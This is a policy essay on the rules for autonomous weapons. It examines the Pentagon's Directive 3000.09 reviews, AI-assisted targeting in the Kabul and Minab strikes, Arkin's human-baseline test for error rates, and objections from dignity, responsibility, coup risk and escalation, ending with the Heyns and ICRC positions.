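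Read literally, the list for the second review requires testing to *assess* the weapon's reliability but doesn't require any particular level of reliability. The tests themselves must demonstrate only that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behavior. Risk to non-targets is a separate item only in the first review, which examines the design before there are test results. In the second review, the reviewers must still verify that troops can use the weapon in accordance with the law of war. Presumably no under secretary would approve a drone that repeatedly attacked buses, but the document leaves that to the reviewers' judgment.

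#### The waiver

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgent need, set a time limit on a waiver, or require anyone to hold the missed review later. Memorandum 11 is stricter about contracts, capping a company's exemption from termination at one year.

The waiver applies only to the approvals and their checklists, so the directive's general requirements for realistic testing and human judgment remain in force. Some such provision is hard to avoid, because a war could make a weapon necessary before three officials had finished reviewing it. But urgent need is not evidence that a weapon works. An exit criterion that officials can set aside under pressure gives the least protection in wartime, when most of the attacks will take place.

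### No number, and an undefined level of judgment

Suppose the drone attacks three farm trucks in 300 realistic trials. The public directive sets no numerical threshold, so the reviewers could not tell from it whether to approve the drone. Under the directive, the testing should give "sufficient confidence," and the standard should match the consequences of an unintended engagement.

The department can reasonably argue against a single numerical threshold for all weapons, because any one figure would be too strict for a gun that shoots down missiles over open sea or too lax for a drone that hunts vehicles near a town. But that is not a reason to approve each weapon without its own threshold, fixed before testing starts so that nobody can adjust it to fit the results. Some classified approvals may have one, but outsiders can't check.

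The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is deliberately vague. The US government explained why in an August 2018 white paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. It called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of human judgment can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of one weapon. A crew defending a ship against missiles has seconds to decide, while a crew hunting a parked launcher may have an hour. On this view, a commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and why to release a weapon, without approving each target.

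The flexibility makes sense, but it also makes the requirement very hard to fail. If a commander's decision to launch the drone into a ten-kilometer square satisfies it, almost any autonomous weapon qualifies. The department could have kept the flexibility and published examples of what is appropriate in a few common cases, such as a defensive gun or a drone searching for vehicles.

Another problem is what the department counts. Its measure is *unintended* engagements, meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. That covers the three farm trucks. It may not cover the Iranian girls' school that US records listed as a military facility, because the missile presumably hit the building that the commander intended. An autonomous weapon that took its targets from the same records could attack schools and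 still record no unintended engagements.

Even a well-written review depends on people following it. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, on Pentagon weapons and other projects that use AI. Officials said these projects don't always closely follow the department's AI guidelines. This doesn't mean an autonomous weapon has wrongly passed senior review, but both reviews require plans or use to be consistent with the department's responsible-AI policy, so loose compliance elsewhere is a reason to ask how strictly reviewers check this.

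### Memorandum 11 and the overdue revision

The Pentagon's 90-day deadline for updating the directive passed on September 3, 2026, and three months later it appears not to have published a new edition. It may have finished one without releasing it, though it cleared the 2023 edition for public release. Until a new text appears, the 2023 edition is the best guide to the rules, and nobody outside the government can be sure what will change.

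The memorandum directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could mean a shorter review or more exemptions. But it also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllability means the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". An operator who watches a drone and can call it back would satisfy that definition, and so perhaps would an engineer who fixes the software after a bad strike. The definition does not require a person to approve an attack beforehand.

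The yearly reviews after the update suit a conditional restriction, because AI changes quickly. But the stated reason for them is the "rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems", and the memorandum does not require reviewers to examine test results or wrongful engagements from the previous year. More capable AI is not necessarily more reliable at choosing targets. If reviewers don't have to examine errors, the department could loosen the rules each year based on what the newest models can do in other fields.

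Two less prominent orders may matter more for an exit criterion. The first gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. The second called for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. Common test methods would at least let reviewers compare weapons, and a range could supply some of the controlled experience that Cummings wants. But the first order provides for publishing the methods only "where appropriate", so the public may never see them. A Senate draft would write some of the directive's testing rules into law.

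### The targeting doctrine and the new command

In June 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the guidance that military staffs follow when they choose what to attack. According to Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report on the internal documents, the Pentagon expects AI to play a more important part in targeting. The Russian headline makes a stronger claim, that the Pentagon "will entrust" AI with choosing targets. Life.ru receives Russian state funding and was reporting secondhand, so the milder claim is safer to rely on. A larger part could mean that software suggests more targets for people to approve, and doctrine of this kind does not exempt any weapon from Directive 3000.09.

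The plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command is firmer. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on September 30 in a speech at the Marine base in Quantico, Virginia (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Vincent writes that the command is meant to combine and improve the military's drone operations. It would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A four-star officer would lead it, and it is also meant to address a purchasing system that has fallen behind the technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). Each service will add its own component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

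The Pentagon's plans had grown quickly. In April, Hegseth was still promising Congress a lower-ranking "sub-unified" command. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office for buying and developing drones, started in late 2025 with $225 million. Bondar and Mande put its budget request for fiscal year 2027 at roughly $54 billion, about 240 times as much.

"Autonomous" is a loose description of the Autonomous Warfare Command, because much of its work will concern cheap drones in general, including many that a person flies or aims. Its creation therefore doesn't mean that the Pentagon has decided to let machines choose targets. Vincent (2026) obtained a November 30 memo, described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that sets a tight schedule. It calls for a nominee for commander by January 7, 2027, and for the command to begin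 operating by October 1. A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, but if Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

The memo's mission statement is about building drones at scale, sustaining them and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap weapons. The passage Vincent quotes does not mention reliability or civilians. The omission may only reflect a division of labor, since Directive 3000.09 would bind the new commander like any other. But the commander will want many drones soon, and the officials who review the autonomous ones will have no published error rate to cite if they want to reject them.

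## The view that matching human soldiers is the right test

Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon has published an error rate that an autonomous weapon would have to meet. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed the conduct of human soldiers as the threshold. In his 2010 paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he did not expect any armed robot to behave perfectly, but he was convinced that robots could obey the law of war better than people do. Fewer civilians would then die, he believed, even if the robots still made mistakes.

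The argument is appealing because it is odd to demand perfection in war. Suppose soldiers would wrongly kill 20 people in some set of situations and a machine would wrongly kill 10. Requiring the machine to wrongly kill no one would keep the soldiers in place, and 10 more people would die.

### Arkin's standard

Arkin's *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013) gave a fuller version of the test, in which robots should obey the law of war better than people do "without mission performance erosion". Without the condition on performance, a robot that never fired would pass. Arkin thought there might even be a moral duty to use robots that met this standard, much as Human Rights Watch had argued for using precision-guided munitions in cities.

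Until then he supported a moratorium, which the UN special rapporteur Christof Heyns had called for that year. Arkin considered a ban premature, though he said he would not oppose one if international society chose it. His position is therefore a conditional restriction with two criteria for lifting it. The second is that nobody may use these weapons until they can show adequate distinction and proportionality, so a robot that only behaved better than an undisciplined militia would still fail.

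He expected the first uses to be narrow, with robots working alongside soldiers in wars between states. He thought robots could reach the standard, "but not soon and not easily". His laboratory had tested a prototype only in simulation.

Arkin's optimism rests mostly on how stress affects people. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car approaching fast has to decide before it arrives whether to fire, because it may carry a bomb. A robot can wait, since losing it costs only money. It also need not feel fear or anger, and it may have better sensors and combine more information in the time available.

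He also hoped that machines would avoid "scenario fulfillment", the habit of fitting new information to existing beliefs. His example is the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's system recorded the airliner climbing while members of the crew reported it descending toward them.

Arkin's last reason is that robots could watch the soldiers they work with and report abuses. This may well be true, but a robot doesn't need a weapon to do it.

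### What the 2006 survey measured

Arkin relied chiefly on a mental health survey of American troops in Iraq to show how far soldiers fall short. A team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines anonymously from August to October 2006. The Army's report is dated that November, and the Pentagon released it the following May. According to Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, it was the first survey in the series to cover ethical behavior, which the Army wanted to examine to improve training.

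Arkin reports that roughly 10% admitted mistreating noncombatants, either by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property unnecessarily. The first two rows below give separate figures for those two acts, as quoted by the blog Bureau of Counterpropaganda (2007). The other rows come from Arkin's list.

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Hit or kicked a noncombatant when not necessary | 4% | 7% |
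| Damaged or destroyed Iraqi property when not necessary | 9% | 12% |
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

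Troops with high levels of anger, heavy combat experience or signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to report mistreatment, which supports Arkin's point about emotion. If everyone answered, the percentages for hitting or kicking represent about 53 soldiers and 31 Marines. The true numbers may be higher, because people rarely exaggerate their own misconduct.

Several rows, however, describe attitudes rather than conduct. The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* cites an official who said that the troops with such thoughts did not act on them or mistreat anyone. That can't be true of the troops in general, since 10% said they had, but the official had a point that the 17% figure shouldn't be read as a measure of conduct.

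More importantly, none of these figures is an error rate for attacks. The survey counted people who had done something at least once, whereas a weapon test counts individual decisions. A Marine who kicked a detainee knew the man was a detainee, so his answer doesn't show how often Marines mistook a farmer for a gunman, the mistake people most fear from a machine. The survey also comes from a counterinsurgency, the kind of war in which Arkin did not expect to use these robots soon.

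His other figures have similar problems. He cites a study of Vietnam in which 8% of men in light combat, a third in moderate combat and all of those in heavy combat had seen atrocities, or had committed or abetted the killing of noncombatants. Because the study counted witnesses and perpetrators together, one murder in front of 30 men could add 30 to the total. These figures are good evidence that soldiers could behave better, but a tester can't use them to set the score a drone has to beat.

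### The Kabul strike

Two American strikes come closer to the errors a targeting test would count. On August 26, 2021, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and many more Afghans at Kabul airport. Three days later, drone operators followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, believing it carried explosives for another attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group and had been loading water containers. The missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

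The Pentagon defended the strike for almost three weeks before calling it a mistake. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, and did not cite AI as a cause. Video showed a child near the car two minutes before the launch, though he considered the child easy to miss.

Confirmation bias is close to what Arkin calls scenario fulfillment, so the Kabul strike supports his argument. It also exposes a problem with his measure, because Said found no violation of the law of war. Testers who scored soldiers only on obeying the law would count no errors in a strike that killed ten civilians. The human baseline therefore has to count wrongful engagements even when no one broke the law.

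### The Minab strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the Iran war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian harm, has identified by name at least 157 people who died, 123 of them children. Iran's prosecutor put the toll at 156, and Iranian state media had earlier given higher figures. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, but several news organizations have cited American officials confirming that US forces hit the school.

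The school stood beside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and US records still listed the school as military. It had its own entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis of satellite images in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In a July letter, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cited press reports that an analyst had noticed the change in 2019. The analyst recorded it in a tool not connected to the main targeting database, and later reviews of the site did not correct the database. Three sources told CNN that planners ignored repeated warnings to recheck the old intelligence, although the Pentagon's target-development software displayed alerts, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

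The role of AI is less certain. In September, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's investigators blamed old intelligence, late updates of satellite images and too much trust in AI, according to Vedomosti's *Bloomberg: в США выявили цепочку ошибок* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven, the military's AI-enabled targeting platform, had recommended the site. In October, David Petraeus, a retired general speaking as an outsider, said he believed a human made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). As of late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings (O'Connor, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026), so nobody outside the investigation can yet tell whether Maven misidentified the site or only passed on a bad database entry.

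If the CNN account of Minab is right, Arkin's supporters can point out that the software raised the right warning and people overrode it, whereas a machine with a firm rule against stale intelligence would not have fired. Critics can reply that the planners who ignored the alerts for "expediency" might also have turned off such a rule. Either way, calmer judgment in the final seconds would probably not have saved the school, because the mistake was already in the records.

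### Why known errors do not give a rate

Calculating an error rate requires the number of errors and the number of occasions on which an error was possible. For Iran, there is at least a rough figure for the second, as O'Connor reports that 13,000 targets were struck in the first month. One wrongful engagement among those would be a rate of about 0.008%, an extremely good record.

But the count of one includes only the error that became undeniable. The New York Times documented damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare sites in Iran. According to Airwars, the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, denied that US munitions had any connection to any of the 39 except Minab. If all 39 were American errors, the rate would be 0.3%, or 39 times as high. That figure would still leave out homes and cars, and it could include clinics damaged by lawful strikes next door, which are not wrongful engagements.

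The Kabul strike gives no clear error rate, because it could be counted as one error among all American drone strikes in Afghanistan or among the very few on cars that analysts suspected of carrying bombs. It also happened in a capital full of reporters, who visited the family and examined the wreckage. If a similar mistake had happened in a remote valley, the military might still be counting the driver as a bomber.

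Larry Lewis, who founded a center on autonomy and AI at the Center for Naval Analyses, told Newsweek that the biggest risk is that no one checks the result afterward, and that this matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. A military that doesn't check can't tell whether its tools have made things better or worse, and it can't provide a baseline for human performance either.

### How to measure a human baseline

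Instead of relying on combat records, evaluators could give people and machines the same task. One published comparison comes close to this. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that human analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time and the Maven software about 60%, so Maven's error rate was about 2.5 times as high. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%.

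These figures come from Pentagon data published in 2024, so they can't be used to judge current software, but they help show what a baseline has to include. They don't cover how accurate people are in bad weather, so we can't tell whether bad weather reduced only the software's accuracy or people's as well. A single accuracy score also combines two different errors, missing a tank and mistaking a tractor for one.

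A better trial could use recorded drone video from missions whose outcome investigators later established. Human crews and the machine would get the same video, files and time to decide. Graders would score both types of error without knowing whether a crew or the machine had made each decision. Some of the files should be wrong, as they were at Minab, to test whether the crews and the machine detect the errors. Exercises on a test range, with actors as civilians, could add what a recording can't supply, such as a driver who stops when someone signals. The trial would have to be large because low error rates are hard to tell apart.

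Even a large trial would probably overstate how well human soldiers perform in battle. Crews on a range are rested and know that nobody will die, while much of Arkin's case rests on how fear and exhaustion affect soldiers. Beating these crews would therefore be harder than passing the test Arkin set. A machine that narrowly lost to them might still do better than soldiers in a real battle, but the trial could not show whether it would.

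### Which people to compare with

Arkin's papers refer to human soldiers in general. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, a later defense of his argument, requires a system to do better than the average human soldier. Amodei's statement instead mentions "highly trained, professional troops". If average crews wrongly attacked 2% of the civilian vehicles they examined and the best-trained crews 0.5%, a drone that wrongly attacked 1% would pass a test based on average crews but fail one based on the best-trained crews.

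The choice of human comparison group should depend on who would make the decision if the drone did not. If a specialist targeting team would otherwise examine a vehicle, the average infantryman is irrelevant. The threshold also changes as soldiers' conduct changes. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (Department of Defense, 2008) records that the Pentagon planned better ethics training after the 2006 survey. If the training worked, a robot that would have passed in 2006 might fail a few years later. More troubling, an army could make its robots look acceptable by neglecting its soldiers. Arkin's separate requirement of lawful conduct provides some protection against this.

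For the United States, the relevant comparison for an autonomous weapon is increasingly a person using AI. After Minab, US Central Command expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. If software can spot an outdated file, a person who sees its warning may outperform both an unaided person and an autonomous weapon. The moral duty Arkin describes would then be to give people better software. But people at Minab reportedly had warnings and ignored them, so testers could not assume that a person with AI would do better. They would need to measure people alone, people with AI, and the weapon alone. When jamming prevents contact with a person, the alternative to an autonomous drone may be an artillery barrage or no attack.

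### Equal averages, different errors

Soldiers and autonomous weapons can have the same error rate but make different kinds of errors, and the difference matters to the people at risk. A soldier may fire at a car because it doesn't slow down, which drivers can learn to do. A drone may fire because it reacts to a roof rack or a shadow, which no driver could guess. Errors also differ in scale. Kabul and Minab would each count as one wrongful engagement, though Minab killed about 16 times as many people.

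Drones that share software could also match soldiers' average error rate but make far more mistakes in a single day. If 1,000 crews each examined one civilian truck a day, with an independent 1% chance of attacking it by mistake, they would make about 10 wrongful attacks a day, usually between 4 and 16. If 1,000 drones did the same job with identical software and a flaw that appears only in a certain light, one day in 100, they would make 1,000 wrongful attacks on that day and none on the other 99. The average would still be 10 a day, but commanders could see months of perfect results before the flaw appeared.

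Real fleets would fall somewhere between these extremes, and people make shared mistakes too, as when everyone who relied on the targeting database had the same wrong entry for the school. Drones are easier to correct, since engineers who find a flaw can fix them all with one update, while retraining an army takes years. That helps only if someone notices the first bad attack and can ground the other drones. Arkin's demand for a gradual introduction in narrow settings would limit the damage, but that safeguard is separate from the comparison with soldiers.

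### More attacks at a lower error rate

Arkin infers that machines that behave better than human soldiers would save noncombatants' lives. That holds if the number of attacks stays the same. If soldiers carry out 1,000 attacks with a 2% error rate, 20 are wrongful. If machines halve the error rate but are cheap enough that commanders order 3,000 attacks, 30 are wrongful. The total falls only if the number of attacks grows by a smaller factor than the error rate shrinks.

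Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and one of Arkin's most persistent critics, made the political version of this objection in *Killing Made Easy*, a chapter in a 2012 collection on robot ethics. He argues that leaders hesitate to start wars partly because their own soldiers die, and that robots weaken this restraint. Arkin lists the lower threshold for war among the objections to his view and says he has answered it elsewhere. In the 2013 paper, he instead writes that peace is always preferable and limits his argument to wars that have already begun because restraint has failed.

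This is a fair limit on what he set out to prove, but it doesn't address extra attacks *during* a war. In Iran, the military used AI to find targets quickly, and by July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. No one can say how many targets the military would have struck without AI, so Iran does not prove that easier targeting causes more attacks. Some extra drone strikes might also replace heavier bombs and spare civilians. Still, anyone who argues for a duty to use the more accurate weapon should estimate how often commanders would use it.

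### Sharkey's case against the comparison

Sharkey also doubted that machines would ever reach the human standard. In *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012), he called for a prohibition on robots that choose their own targets. He argued that their sensors could not tell fighters from civilians, and that programmers had no definition of a civilian to put into code, because the law mostly defines civilians as people who are not combatants. Even with good sensors, a robot would lack the common sense to understand what people around it were doing. Sharkey also objected to terms such as "ethical governor", Arkin's name for part of his design, because he thought they led people to credit software with moral abilities it didn't have.

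Arkin replied that calling something impossible does not make it so, and gave supersonic aircraft and self-driving cars as examples. He argued that a robot would not need all of a person's moral faculties for a narrow task, and he saw no fundamental scientific barrier. His position on definitions has since become stronger, because modern image recognition learns from labeled examples and nobody has to write out what a civilian looks like. But the status of a civilian, or of a wounded or surrendering soldier, often depends on conduct. Arkin listed recognizing soldiers who are out of the fight among the unsolved problems.

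The philosopher Robert Sparrow reviews two rounds of this debate in *Robots and Respect* (2016) and gives Arkin more credit than Sharkey does. He argues that the ethical case for autonomous targeting, at least in restricted settings, is stronger than critics have acknowledged. He still wants a prohibition because, he argues, such weapons fail to show the respect owed even to enemies, and a lower error rate would not change that.

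## The view that no test result would be enough

Sparrow wants these weapons prohibited because he thinks they fail to show the respect owed even to an enemy. Other opponents argue that nobody could fairly be blamed for a machine's choice, that obedient weapons would remove a check on whoever commands them, or that two reliable systems could draw their owners into a war neither wanted. A low error rate in testing would answer none of these objections, though other kinds of evidence might answer some.

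### Dignity

Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said before the November 2026 treaty talks that machines "should never be allowed to decide who lives and dies on a battlefield" (The Straits Times, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, 2026). On that view, no test result would justify lifting the restriction.

Peter Asaro gave this idea a legal basis in his 2012 article *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems*, where he compared killing in war with passing judgment in court. A judge applies rules to facts, but she also decides whether the rules fit the case and understands what a conviction means for the accused. Asaro argued that killing someone needs at least as much justification as convicting them, so a person has to consider whether the death is necessary and may not hand that duty to an automatic process.

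Christof Heyns made a similar case in his 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, as special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. He wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality" and should not have power over life and death. He added that if it is inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, no level of technical competence could justify it.

But much of the killing in modern war already happens without such deliberation. A gunner who shells a wood 20 kilometers away doesn't know who is in it and never considers any of them individually. If dignity requires a person to consider each death, it rules out a good deal of artillery too. If it requires only that a person decide on each attack, a commander who sends a drone into a small area for ten minutes, knowing what it will do there, may satisfy it. Test results would then matter, because the commander can't know what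 the drone will do without them. Critics can answer that the drone, unlike a shell, sorts the people in view into those to kill and those to spare. That difference is real, but it isn't obvious why being killed by the weapon that doesn't distinguish would be better.

How much test results matter also depends on whether dignity is an absolute bar or one consideration among several. In the earlier example, soldiers would wrongly kill 20 people and a machine 10. Someone who treats dignity as absolute has to accept the ten extra deaths, and would have to accept a thousand. Someone who gives it great but limited weight could accept the machine if the gap were large enough. Tests can't prove a view about dignity wrong, but they can show how many more people would die if the machine were rejected because of it.

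Human Rights Watch also appeals to public opinion. Its *Heed the Call* (2018) invokes the Martens clause, a provision of the law of war under which the "dictates of public conscience" protect people where no treaty does. Polls can roughly measure public conscience. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026), written for the advocacy group Lex International, reports a survey in which 94% of British respondents supported a treaty to control the use of AI weapons. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against these weapons, published the survey. The treaty respondents supported would not necessarily ban the weapons.

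Public opinion can also change with the facts. In survey experiments Michael Horowitz published in 2016, before he joined the Pentagon, Americans' opposition to autonomous weapons fell when they read that the weapons worked better than the alternatives or would protect US troops. A long record of accurate attacks might therefore weaken the appeal to public conscience, but it would not affect Asaro's argument.

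### Responsibility

Sparrow made his best-known argument in *Killer Robots* (2007), before his argument about respect. He imagined an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. If a pilot did this, a court could try the pilot for a war crime. Sparrow asked who could be held responsible when there is no pilot. The programmers may have warned of the risk, and they can't predict everything a learning system will do. The commanding officer didn't choose the target, and the more freedom the machine has, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its choices. Nobody can punish the machine, because it can't suffer. Sparrow held that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and he concluded that using such a weapon would be unethical.

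Defenders of command responsibility reply that officers already answer for things they don't fully control. A captain can't dictate what each soldier does in a firefight but is still accountable for training them, choosing their mission and stopping abuses. Marcus Schulzke argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that commanders, developers and political leaders can share the blame for what a machine does in much the same way. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt pointed out that year that a person still decides to launch the weapon and is accountable for that decision, as with any other weapon.

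The legal doctrine of command responsibility fits machines less well than its name suggests. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, commanders are liable if they fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about. A machine has no intent and therefore commits no crime, as Human Rights Watch objected in *Mind the Gap* (2015). The commander could still be liable for the decision to launch, which investigators would judge partly by the weapon's test results.

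Suppose trials show that a drone attacks one in 1,000 of the civilian vehicles it sees in open desert, but one in 20 in a town. An officer who releases it over a town takes a known risk, and an investigator can prove that the risk was known. Published error rates would therefore close much of Sparrow's responsibility gap, especially if officials also defined the places, times, target types and conditions for which they have approved the weapon (its operating envelope).

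They would not close it completely. If the drone destroys a family's car in the desert while operating within its envelope, and such errors are occurring at the rate everyone accepted, each person involved may have acted properly. Better reliability makes such deaths rarer but also makes each one harder to blame on anybody, since it is reasonable to trust a very reliable machine. Militaries already have this problem when a guided bomb's fin jams. A human decision does not guarantee that someone is punished for a mistake either. The Pentagon disciplined nobody for the 2021 Kabul strike, although Sparrow could reply that people made that choice and could have been held responsible for it.

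New law could solve part of the remaining problem. In *War Torts* (2016), the law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed making states liable for serious violations by autonomous weapons even when no individual has committed a crime. This would compensate the family in the car. But someone who thinks that every wrongful killing needs a culprit would still object, whatever the evidence about the weapon.

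### Soldiers who can refuse

In January 2026, a month before he called AI too unreliable for autonomous weapons, Dario Amodei worried in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* about weapons that would work extremely well. He described swarms of millions or even billions of armed drones, with powerful AI aboard and a stronger AI coordinating them. Such a force might defeat any army, and a government could also use it to suppress dissent by following every citizen around. Autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Amodei mainly feared that a drone army would need too few "fingers on the button", so a handful of people could operate it without anyone else's cooperation.

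Bondar and Mande estimate that a small-drone strike takes three to six people, so a thousand simultaneous strikes would now require roughly 3,000 to 6,000 people to cooperate. With autonomous drones, a few officials and some technicians might be enough.

Soldiers' refusals have sometimes stopped a government or a coup. In August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed soon afterward. In Beijing in 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but his superiors replaced him and his troops went in. Refusal is a weaker check than the argument may suggest, but a ruler who needs thousands of people to obey still runs a risk that dependable drones would remove.

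On this argument, better reliability makes autonomous weapons more dangerous. A drone that often loses its way or attacks the wrong people is a poor tool for a coup, and fixing those faults makes it more useful for one.

Designers could try to build a weapon that refuses unlawful orders, and testers could check whether it refuses an order to attack a crowd. But whoever controls the software could remove the refusal, so the evidence that would count is mostly about institutions. An inspector could find out how many people must agree before a fleet launches, whether a court or legislature can stop the launch, and whether one official with stolen passwords could bypass all of these controls.

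Amodei himself leaned this way. He suggested that branches of government other than the executive might need a role in oversight, and he asked for great caution rather than a ban, which is compatible with his company's "not yet". People who don't trust any government to keep such safeguards once it owns the drones would want a permanent ban. Even they could make exceptions for weapons such as a ship's anti-missile gun, which is no use against protesters, because the danger comes from large numbers of weapons that can target people.

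### Escalation between reliable systems

Two automated systems can each work as intended and still produce a result that neither owner wants. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen found a textbook called *The Making of a Fly* on sale at Amazon for more than a million dollars. Two sellers were evidently using software to set their prices. One set its price at 0.9983 times its competitor's, to be slightly cheaper. The competitor charged 1.270589 times the cheaper price, perhaps because it had no copy and would have to buy one to fill an order. Each rule was sensible alone, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 each round, until it passed $23 million.

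Opponents of lethal autonomy fear an armed version of this. Suppose two countries' patrol drones both return fire a little more heavily than they receive it, to deter further attacks. Each design passes every test its makers set. After one stray shot, the exchange could grow faster than any officer could follow. Paul Scharre, who helped write the original Directive 3000.09, warned of such interactions in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame run by researchers at RAND, an American research institute, in which both sides used many autonomous systems. It reports that the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. One wargame is weak evidence of how often this would happen, but it shows that experienced players can fail to prevent it.

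An army can test its drones against copies of themselves and simulated enemies, but not against the enemy's actual software, which the enemy keeps secret and keeps changing. Rivals could in theory hold joint trials, but each would show the other how to beat its drones. Evidence could therefore answer this objection, but nobody is likely to obtain it.

Governments could still reduce the risk without knowing the enemy's software. They could require a person's approval before a system escalates its response, or keep autonomous patrols away from a rival's forces in peacetime. They could also cap return fire, though a cap would be hardest to apply to weapons that defend against sudden or mass attacks. A ban on autonomous targeting would not remove the danger either, because an uncrewed ship that maneuvers aggressively could start a fight without selecting any target.

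### The moratorium Heyns proposed

Despite his view of machines and dignity, Heyns asked the UN for national moratoria rather than a permanent ban. In the 2013 report, he asked the Human Rights Council to call on all states to suspend at least the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of what he called lethal autonomous robotics. A panel of experts in fields such as law, robotics, military operations and ethics would study the subject and publish its findings within a year. Each moratorium would last until states had agreed on an international framework for the future of these weapons.

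Heyns's condition for ending the moratorium was a diplomatic agreement on a framework, not a finding about how well the weapons work, and he set no error rate for them to meet. The framework could have been a ban, testing standards or loose guidelines, and agreement on any of these would have ended the moratorium.

By including testing, he also made evidence harder to get, because states that followed his wording literally could not have produced the proof of adequate performance that Arkin wanted. He probably included testing because governments find it hard to give up a weapon they have already built and tried. A moratorium on deployment and use alone would have done less to prevent that problem, but it would have allowed the tests.

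The Human Rights Council never issued the call. Instead, in November 2013, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects, agreed to discuss the subject, and they have done so since 2014.

### The Red Cross position

In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict and helps victims of war, adopted a position that combines the two kinds of rule. Its president presented the position to the CCW that December in *Autonomous weapon systems raise ethical concerns for society* (Maurer, 2021), asking governments to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or designed to target humans, and to regulate all others strictly.

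The ban on unpredictable weapons covers those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Evidence could therefore take a weapon outside the ban, without any amendment to the treaty, by showing that engineers understand it well enough. By summer 2026, the CCW's expert group had a version of this rule in its draft. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports the draft's prohibition on using weapons whose effects in an attack users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and the accompanying requirement for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments". The draft asks for targeting functions that are "adequately predictable and reliable", which leaves the same gap as the Pentagon's directive.

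The ICRC wants to prohibit "in all circumstances" any autonomous weapon that reacts to the presence, proximity or contact of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The ban would have no provision for lifting it, so even a drone with a perfect record of telling gunmen from farmers would be illegal.

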